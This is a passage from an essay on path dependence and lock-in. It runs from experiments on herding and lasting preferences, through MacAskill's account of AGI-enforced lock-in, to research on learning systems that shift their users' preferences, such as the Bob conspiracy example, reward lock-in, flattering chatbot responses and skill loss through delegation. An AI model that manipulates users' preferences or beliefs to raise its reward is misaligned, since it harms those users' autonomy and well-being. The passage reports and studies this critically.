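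Before the replication was published, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in a blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that its results were entirely consistent with the original ones. But other economists have also found weaker effects than Ariely and his colleagues did. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, quoted in another blog post, *Replicating anchoring effects*, found only very weak effects for common market goods. The effect may depend on people taking the number as a hint about the price. When people got the number by rolling a die, so that it was obviously meaningless, it had little or no effect on the price they asked for a bottle of wine.

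### Eight versions of one chart

The students in the auctions agreed with their own group and differed from other groups. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, found a similar pattern in music, with a far larger sample. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly users of a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. The researchers assigned these participants at random to eight worlds, all of which started with no downloads.

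The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 2, 4 and 8 per cent of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 2, 4 and 6 points, which average 4. Songs' shares differed more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. In all eight worlds, the most popular songs also had a larger share of downloads, and the least popular a smaller share, than among independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them at random in a grid.

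A song's success depended partly on its quality, which the researchers measured as its share of downloads among listeners who could not see other people's choices. This measure shows only how much a similar audience liked a song, so the experiment cannot show whether listeners in any world had good taste. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs in the middle varied most in rank from world to world, which suggests that accidents matter most where people would otherwise have found the options about equally good.

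In each world, the winning song would have looked like the obvious favourite, because people appeared to agree more when they knew more about each other's choices. Only someone who could compare the worlds would have known how easily another song could have won. The same is true of a city where everyone votes for the same party or admires the same kind of life.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment, with 12,207 participants, that tested whether songs would recover from false popularity figures. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the result to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the chart as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered in the long run. Here too, a large difference in quality eventually had an effect, while smaller ones could remain hidden.

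Neither experiment tracked its listeners afterwards, so nobody knows whether the people who downloaded a song still liked it a month later. Each person in the original experiment could take part only once, so a song stayed popular only if new listeners kept downloading it. A fashion can last much longer than any one person's enthusiasm for it, as long as newcomers keep copying those who came before.

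### Philosophers and the order of examples

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether people resist such influences when they reason carefully about something important. They gave familiar moral puzzles in different orders to several hundred professional philosophers, who do this kind of reasoning for a living, as well as to other academics and people outside universities.

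Some of the puzzles involved a runaway trolley that will kill five people. A bystander can save them in one version by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in another by pushing someone into its path. People who consider pushing first tend to be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley afterwards. The order of the puzzles affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed at the end, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect.

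In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers made some participants pause before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

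These results count against Rawls's hope that careful reflection would reduce the influence of what a person came across first. They don't refute it, because pausing during a questionnaire is very different from arguing for years with colleagues who disagree. If a philosopher's opinion depends on the order of the questions, it may also change back the next time someone asks. The influence of question order would be much more serious if she published a paper defending the principle she happened to endorse, then spent ten years replying to her critics.

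### Migrants and their groceries

Brand preferences are trivial by comparison, but they are some of the best evidence on how quickly a difference fades. Americans in different states tend to buy different brands of the same groceries. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow used data on what about 38,000 households bought and where their members had lived before. A person who has moved sees the same shelves, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours, so if she still buys differently, her past is a likely reason.

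When people moved to a new state, about 60 per cent of the gap between their brand purchases and those typical of the new state closed immediately. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close. If a brand of coffee has 60 per cent of the market in one state and 20 per cent in another, someone who moves from the first to the second would start by buying it about 36 per cent of the time, and more than 20 years later would still buy it about 28 per cent of the time.

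The two parts of the gap correspond to Bowles's distinction between new behaviour and a new preference. The 60 per cent that closed at once depended on what the shops in her old state sold and at what price, while the rest reflected preferences she took with her. The researchers estimated that such preferences explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

The migrants could easily have tried the local coffee, so their old preferences probably lasted because nothing gave them a reason to change. This is harmless for coffee, but it suggests that people can stay at a worse endpoint for decades, even when they could easily leave, if they have no reason to look for a better one.

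### East and West Germans

The division of Germany produced a difference with higher stakes, in what people thought the state should do. A communist government ran the East for about forty years while the West had a market economy, and the two reunited in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared how people from the two sides answered a question in a large German household survey in 1997 and 2002. The question was whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for people who are ill, old or out of work.

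East Germans favoured state support more than West Germans did, and the difference was greatest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. The two groups had moved closer together by 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the difference would take one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years, to disappear completely. It would shrink partly as individuals changed their minds and partly as young people who had grown up in a united country replaced the oldest.

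Any forecast from two surveys depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose the gap was 20 points in 1997 and 17 points in 2002. If it keeps shrinking by 3 points every five years, it will be gone about 28 years after 2002. If it instead shrinks by 15 per cent of what remains every five years, which fits the two surveys equally well, it will still be about 7 points by then and will never quite reach zero. It could also shrink for a while and then stop.

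It is also unclear how much of the gap communism caused. In 2020, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that many social and economic differences between the two regions already existed before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed. Some of the difference in attitudes may therefore come from these earlier differences and from who left, rather than from life under different governments. Random assignment, as at Sciences Po or in the eight musical worlds, avoids this problem, but researchers could not randomly assign people to live in East or West Germany.

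Differences that last 20 to 40 years are temporary for a country but close to permanent for a person. An East German who was fifty in 1990 might not live to see the gap close. If the influence of her first friends halves every 20 years, the woman who moved to the city at twenty-five will still have a quarter of it at sixty-five.

### From lasting to locked in

Over much longer periods, all such differences might seem bound to disappear. William MacAskill calls this the "wash out" objection in his essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). People who raise it doubt that anyone can predictably make the distant future better or worse, except by affecting whether humanity becomes extinct, because extinction would last. They conclude that preventing extinction matters far more than improving the future that survivors would have.

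MacAskill argues that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, the chance of the region staying empty would be about a quarter. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, so people would have to judge whether one civilisation is better than another to decide how much preventing it matters. Those who fear that AI will replace humanity have to make the same judgement, because the AI would probably build a civilisation too.

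MacAskill answers the rest of the objection by arguing that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future. A roulette wheel is very unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest in one slot. The Ergodic Theorem that Page draws on does not rule this out, because it assumes fixed rules, and MacAskill argues that new technology will change the rules.

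MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that does not fade over time. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened, it must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change how good people should expect the future to be. Brand preferences could easily have turned out differently, but they clearly do not last that long.

Lock-in is a stronger form of it. *What is lock-in* credits Stafforini and Vandermerwe with defining a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

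Under this second definition, lock-in can happen even if everything keeps changing. Suppose either the United States or China becomes the dominant power and then keeps changing its laws for thousands of years. Its rise to dominance still counts as lock-in if the range of laws it might end up with is much narrower than the range that was possible before. The definition also covers rulers who could change their society but never will. It has no sharp boundary, since "notable" and "trivial" are matters of degree. MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of persistent path-dependence.

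MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is then 50² = 2,500. If events this century moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, the variance would fall to 0.79 × 0.21 × 100², or about 1,660, which is about a third less. The outcome would still be uncertain, but much of what determines it would already have happened. The estimate of a third is MacAskill's own judgement, and he attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

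### How a difference could become permanent

In the German case, the gap narrowed because the border opened, people changed their minds and older people died. Forethought describes technologies that could prevent such changes. Most of these technologies depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can.

The first possibility is an institution that AGI enforces. Suppose one country becomes dominant and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and uphold the constitution, and designs all its military and police robots to obey the constitution too. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. As later systems learn and change, officials can reload the original and check whether the new ones still have the same aims. MacAskill compares this to summoning the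 ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two American founders, to ask what the US constitution means. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty that neither could break.

Very long lives would have a similar effect. Until now, even the most entrenched rulers have died. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have ruled indefinitely and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A medical treatment that stopped ageing would also let rulers keep their power, but it wouldn't let them copy themselves.

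People could also design their successors. Children rarely share all of their parents' values, and some of what people regard as moral progress may depend on this. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds. But if most future beings are AI systems, whoever creates them will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been designed to approve of him. MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship is much more likely than one whose people secretly hate it. It would be the endorsed but worse case across a whole society, and nobody left would remember any other standpoint.

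The last technology in this group is self-modification. People can already influence their own preferences a little, for example by choosing their friends, but not reliably. With precise control, a religious zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence, or someone could make himself want to obey a certain teacher and want to keep that desire, which would lead him to resist later changes to it. MacAskill notes that ordinary people might also be pressured to prove their sincerity by making their disapproval of unpopular opinions unshakeable.

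Other developments would remove the shocks that have overturned established orders in the past. Once a society had discovered nearly everything there is to discover, no new invention could upset it. A single world power would have no rivals to overthrow it. If technology made it much easier to defend a star system than to attack one, whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely, so the first allocation of stars would matter for as long as civilisation lasted.

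A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, then uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall in the end. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Whether its effects last therefore depends on how quickly its risk of losing power declines.

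History offers plenty of evidence that rulers would try to make their values permanent. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The evidence that anyone could succeed for ever is much weaker because it consists of arguments about technologies that do not exist. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that would reliably enforce a constitution for a century, let alone a million years. If people tried anyway, the AI might also preserve their mistakes.

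MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will happen, only that they are likely enough to be worth working on. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

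### What reversibility changes

A difference between two endpoints matters far more if people cannot undo it. Suppose a society must choose between two ways of organising itself. One is worse by 1 unit of well-being a year, but nobody knows which, so the society has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the worse one. If people discovered the mistake after 30 years and lost another 10 units correcting it, the expected loss would be 0.5 × (30 + 10) = 20 units. If they could never correct it and the society lasted 10,000 years, the expected loss would be 5,000 units, 250 times as much.

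If the two ways were equally good, the loss would be zero whether or not the difference lasted. Permanence multiplies any loss, so it matters little when the two ways are equally good and a great deal when one is regretted. But people often cannot tell which case they are in. Someone who is sure that the climber and the chorister are equally well off can ignore whether either could change her life, but even a 10 per cent doubt is some reason to care.

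Permanence also makes mistakes harder to discover. If nobody can leave an endpoint, Mill's test will soon have no witnesses who have moved in both directions. A society that had designed its citizens to approve of it could hold a free vote on its constitution every year, but the result would not be evidence either way about whether the constitution was good. People who are free to leave are still stuck if they would not want to leave even when they had good reason to.

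This does not mean that everything should be easy to reverse. MacAskill points out that refusing to lock in values may seem reckless, because it risks a future in which fascists take over. Most people would be glad to learn that slavery could never return. But a fascist could use the same argument to justify making sure that democracy never returned, and he might be just as certain that he was right. Locking in a ban on slavery is less dangerous than locking in a complete set of values, because the ban leaves people free to discover that they were wrong about almost everything else.

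The choice between the sect and the choir raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The sect asks the newcomer to hand over her savings and stop speaking to her family, and after a few years she would have little to go back to. The choir asks for a small fee each term. If she cannot tell beforehand which group would be better for her, she has good reason to try the choir first, because she could still change her mind.

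## How learning systems push people towards one endpoint

The colleague who took the newcomer to the climbing wall gained little from her becoming a climber. If an app had suggested where to go instead, the company behind it might have earned much more if she settled into one way of life rather than another. A learning system is a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts accordingly. If its actions also change what they want, it helps determine where they settle, even if nobody designed it to.

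### The feedback loop

Suppose a video app shows the newcomer some climbing clips. She watches a few, becomes slightly keener on climbing, and watches more clips the next day. The app then shows her even more. In each round, the system acts, the person changes, and the changed person supplies the next feedback.

An app that repeats whatever she watched last can settle her taste by accident, much as an early maroon ball tilts Page's urn towards maroon. An app that maximises her viewing over several years can also gain viewing time by changing her taste. Suppose her taste for climbing is 0.38, just below the dividing point of 0.4, so it would fade if the app left her alone. A month of climbing clips would raise it to 0.42. The clips bore her, and she watches four hours less than usual that month. But once she has settled as a climber, she watches three hours more each week than she would have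 otherwise, so the app recovers the loss within a fortnight. The app gains this time whether or not climbing would be a better life for her than singing.

Nobody at the company has to plan this. If engineers test several versions of the app and keep the one with the most viewing after a year, they may choose one that turns people into climbers and never find out why it did so well.

Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't break the loop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and be content.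 This is the endorsed but worse case, with an assistant in place of the sect. People's answers can also depend on how a system asks. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers often describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed rule determines the reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

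- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *Θ*, the person's possible states of mind, which include her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences
- *A*, the actions available to the system
- *T*, the probability of each next state of the world and of her mind, given the present ones and the system's action
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, a separate reward rule for each state of mind θ, which gives the rating she would assign to any action and its result while in that state

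The same event can therefore have several different ratings, and the model leaves open which of them should count.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them to him and his ordinary self if it left him alone. Ordinary Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Converted Bob rates being left alone at −100 and seeing conspiracy theories at 100.

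Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the system acts three times. If it always leaves him alone, he rates each action 10, for a total of 30. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, ordinary Bob rates the first action −100 and converted Bob rates the other two 100 each, for a total of 100. Over H steps, the totals are 10H and 100H − 200, so converting him gives the higher total whenever there are at least three steps.

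| Over three steps | Ratings he gives at the time | Ordinary Bob's ratings throughout | Converted Bob's ratings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| System leaves him alone | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| System shows conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

A rating lower than −100 might better reflect how much ordinary Bob hates the idea of conversion, but it wouldn't reliably prevent it. If he rated the first action at −1,000, a system with three steps would not convert him. But converted Bob could then rate conspiracy theories at 1,000, which would make conversion worthwhile again. If each self can pick numbers to get its own way, the numbers no longer measure how much either of them cares.

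The paper also describes Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she rates them at 100 and −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer and not of the system that converted Bob. No rule that uses only the ratings and the probabilities could treat the two cases differently, so whoever designs the system has to make some judgement about exercise and conspiracy theories.

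### Eight objectives and their faults

Choosing which of a person's selves should count becomes a practical problem when a developer has to tell a machine what to maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The third column gives the best policy for Bob under each objective, if he starts as his ordinary self and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob | Main fault |
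|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Convert him | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Convert him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Can stop him from changing for the better |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have developed without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better ones |
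| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, with no change to how they would naturally develop | Leave him alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | His present ones, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave him alone | One dissenting self can block any action |

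Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged objective, because it uses the wishes of an idealized humanity. The last objective in the table, named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", allows a policy only if every self would find it at least as good as inaction. It then chooses an allowed policy to which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Ordinary Bob objects to conversion, so the system does nothing. Diana's trainer faces the same numbers, so it would have to leave her on the couch.

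A system that uses a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to influence him, even though changing his preferences would not change how the system scores. In the paper's example, Derek longs to be a poet, although it would make him unhappy. A system that maximises his initial ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system still pushes him to continue, because only his initial ambition counts. The natural-shifts objective produces the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone.

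According to Carroll and colleagues, feeds that maximise clicks over time are closest to real-time reward. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare responses after reading them. This somewhat resembles final reward, since a response can win by flattering or misleading the person judging it. It is also partly myopic if people judge one response at a time. These comparisons are between idealised models and real training methods, so they show what such training could favour but not how much it has influenced people.

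### Reward lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers first ask him what he wants. A system that maximises his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his ordinary self and objects, the system will convert him again, because it counts only his initial preferences. Carroll and his co-authors use the term "reward lock-in" for cases where a system unnaturally keeps a person in one state of mind while he uses it. Unlike the society-wide lock-in that MacAskill describes, reward lock-in can affect a single person and last only as long as he uses the system.

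Asking Bob again every month might not free him, because if the system has kept him converted, he will say that he still wants conspiracy theories. The paper's milder example is a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who at first approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot may encourage these habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

In the climbing model, a settled climber who lost more than 0.6 of her taste would go on to lose the rest. If an app pushed her taste back above 0.4 after every such loss, she could never settle at 0. The app would have removed one of her two endpoints without changing her preferences on ordinary days.

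### Short and long horizons

Long-run rewards can give a system an incentive to change people. Building systems that consider only the next step removes some kinds of influence. A system that maximises Bob's real-time ratings over one or two steps leaves him alone, because the benefit of converting him would take longer to arrive.

But some influence increases a system's reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that optimizes only for today's click will use the headline, while one that optimizes over the next month may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons.

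They also prove a result about systems that maximise real-time reward over very long periods. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, a system can move her from the first to the second but not back, and the effects of its actions are certain. If the best average reward the system can get is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes her. This holds even if the gain is small and the initial loss is large. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points at first and then brings an extra 0.1 points a day becomes worthwhile after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The proof shows that the incentive exists, but a real system would have to discover this strategy and operate for long enough to benefit.

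### Skill and delegation

A person can also drift to a worse endpoint when neither she nor the system is trying to change her. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who does many similar tasks and passes some of them to an AI. Her tendency to delegate is a habit, and so a preference in Bowles's broad sense. Let s be her skill from 0 to 1, p the share of tasks she delegates, and a the AI's skill. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

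ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, she improves through the tasks she does herself and loses skill through the ones she delegates, at a rate that depends on D. In the second, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure how badly she and the AI perform. She delegates more when the AI performs better than she does and less when it performs worse, and k is how quickly she adjusts.

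The model has two attractors, one where a person has full skill and delegates nothing, and one where she has no skill and delegates everything. With the paper's default values of a = 0.5, D = 2 and k = 3, a person as skilled as the AI is on the boundary between the two if she delegates a third of her tasks. If two people both have a skill of 0.5, and one delegates 30 per cent of her tasks and the other 36 per cent, the first ends with full skill and the second with none.

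Someone near the dividing line can improve for a while and still end up at the worse endpoint. A learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 per cent of her tasks immediately lowers her average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. Her skill then rises to about 0.44. But she delegates more and more because the AI is still better, and eventually her skill falls to zero. Her average error ends at 0.25, the same as the AI's. In this model, it would have fallen to zero if she had never used the AI.

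If she had always delegated exactly 30 per cent, her skill would have settled at about 0.54 from any starting point above zero. Two endpoints exist only because the amount she delegates responds to her results. A better AI makes the low-skill endpoint easier to reach. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the person who started with a skill of 0.5 and started by delegating 30 per cent also ends with no skill.

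Huang and Vishnoi do not fit the model to human behaviour. They assume that practice eventually makes everyone perfect and that an unused skill disappears completely, which exaggerates the gap between the endpoints. The low-skill endpoint is less obviously bad if the AI is excellent. With an AI skill of 0.99, her final error would be 0.0001. She would still have lost an ability, which matters by Sen's standard, but she might mind the loss no more than most people mind being unable to shoe a horse.

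### One adviser for everyone

A chatbot trained on everybody's feedback may draw its users towards the same endpoint, whereas personalised feeds can send different people to different ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population settles on something false.

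In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making her own noisy measurements. She also tells the AI what she believes, and it combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. She mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief.

Suppose there are 100 people, each with one unit of evidence. The AI gives each person's evidence a fifth of its stated weight, so it has 20 units. Each person then gives the AI's evidence a fifth of its weight and adds 4 units to her own 1, although nobody has measured anything new. After the next exchange, those 4 units come back to her as 16. If the AI and the people instead gave each other's evidence a twentieth of its weight, the AI would have 5 units, each person would add only 0.25, and the repeated evidence would shrink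 with each further exchange.

More generally, if λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the echo grows when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a group above the threshold is certain to settle on a false estimate. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, but repetition makes the influence of the earliest ones grow exponentially, so later measurements never correct the early errors. At or below the threshold, everyone converges on the truth. A group of 100 people passes the threshold if each level of trust is above one tenth.

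"False" here only means not exactly right. If the early measurements were good, the group could settle close to the truth, though with far too much confidence. People may also trust an AI less on any one question as it combines more opinions, in which case a larger population would not automatically pass the threshold. The model leaves out fact-checking and knowledge that the AI gains from sources other than its users, both of which would work against the effect. The model also concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies more directly to a belief about carbon taxes than to a taste for climbing.

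### Simulated users

In an early simulation, a recommender system exploited the chance to change its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented artificial users' preferences as directions, measured in degrees, with most starting near 130 degrees. The users tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Users with preferences in some directions also chose more predictably than others, which made it easier to give them what they wanted.

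The researchers compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised engagement over a longer period. The figures are average totals for 1,000 simulated sequences of choices.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Short-term system | Long-term system |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

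The long-term system did better when judged by users' preferences at the time, but by the preferences they began with, the items they chose had slightly negative value. The system had moved most of its users' preferences into one small region, while the preferences of users who saw random recommendations stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The short-term system pushed users in the same direction as the long-term system, but less strongly.

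The researchers designed the users to be easier to satisfy in some directions than in others, so that the long-term system would have something to exploit. The result shows that ordinary training can find such an opportunity without anyone pointing it out, but not how common such opportunities are among real people.

Qiu and colleagues simulated their own loop with 100 artificial people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held a written opinion on a topic from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the artificial people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. The researchers told them how much to trust it. Another model then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

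On all four topics, the opinions ended close together, near 0.1 or 0.9. In one run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But one language model simulated every participant, and it may change its stated opinion much more readily than a person would. The simulated participants also didn't argue with each other or have experiences between consultations, as real people do.

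### Records of real conversations

To get evidence from people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They removed many messages that seemed to come from automated applications and extracted the ideas from the rest. They then arranged these ideas in a tree of related concepts and measured how far apart the users' ideas were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

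Overall, users' ideas on these topics became less diverse over time in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. By the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. If the site's users had only been changing gradually, the trend should have stayed much the same through each switch. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the switches and were less clear for the third.

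The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check whether the change came only from different people using the site. In all six variants of this analysis, diversity was lower after new model versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant. For the main measure, the probability of seeing an effect this large by chance was 7 per cent.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks, for example, so people would use it more for those. The range of subjects people discuss with a chatbot is also a poor guide to the range of their beliefs, since a woman who stops asking it about religion may have found a priest she prefers to ask.

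### Experiments on people

Experiments provide much better evidence that AI can change a person's views. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

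*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two more experiments, with a total of 2,582 people. An AI assistant suggested endings for sentences about issues including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias did not meaningfully reduce it. Most participants did not notice the bias. Clara's flatmate, who hid articles to turn her against eating meat, also relied on her not noticing.

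These experiments measured attitudes just after people finished writing, so they cannot show whether the shifts lasted. Experiments with chatbots have followed people for longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. This is Bob's case in reverse, and it shows that an AI's influence can be both lasting and welcome.

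Other shifts faded more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots on almost 77,000 people in Britain. When the researchers contacted some of them again after a month, roughly 40 per cent of the original change in political opinions remained.

Experiments on social media feeds have had mixed results. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment in which they rearranged the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. People who saw fewer posts hostile to their political opponents felt about 2 points warmer towards the other side on a 100-point scale. But in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one for three months, and found no significant effect on political polarisation.

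In all of these studies, researchers fixed the system's behaviour rather than letting it learn from the participants. They therefore tested only one part of the loop, whether a system can change people. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closer to testing the whole loop in 2024. People looked at groups of faces and called them mostly sad 53 per cent of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers then became more likely to call the faces sad themselves. The loop made a small bias larger, but the task was a quick judgement about pictures, where people have little reason to defend their first answer.

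### Small shifts and chosen sources

A half-point shift straight after writing a paragraph doesn't show that someone has settled on a new preference. If the climber's taste falls from 1 to 0.9 after an evening of choral videos, it will return to 1. But the same push could have moved the newcomer across the dividing point in her first week, and her taste would have kept moving after the push stopped. An average over thousands of people can hide this difference. Researchers would need to measure how settled people were beforehand and follow them long enough to see which way their preferences went.

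Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, calls autocomplete's influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even a small shift could matter if one system pushes millions of people the same way. If voters are split 51 to 49 on a proposal, for example, changing the minds of 2 per cent of them in the same direction could reverse the result. But other chatbots, newspapers and friends push in other directions. How far these influences cancel out depends on how alike the systems are and how many of them people use.

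People also choose what they see. Someone whose feed is full of climbing videos may have taken up climbing because of the feed, or the feed may show her climbing because she was already a climber. Qiu and colleagues report that many studies, including randomised trials, have found that recommendation systems create echo chambers, but that others have found the opposite, and that reviews of the research have reached no definite conclusion. The formal models mostly leave out people's ability to choose. Bob cannot close the app, and the learner who delegates a third of her tasks never decides to do them herself for a month because she misses being good at them.

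## How to design a system that changes the people it learns from

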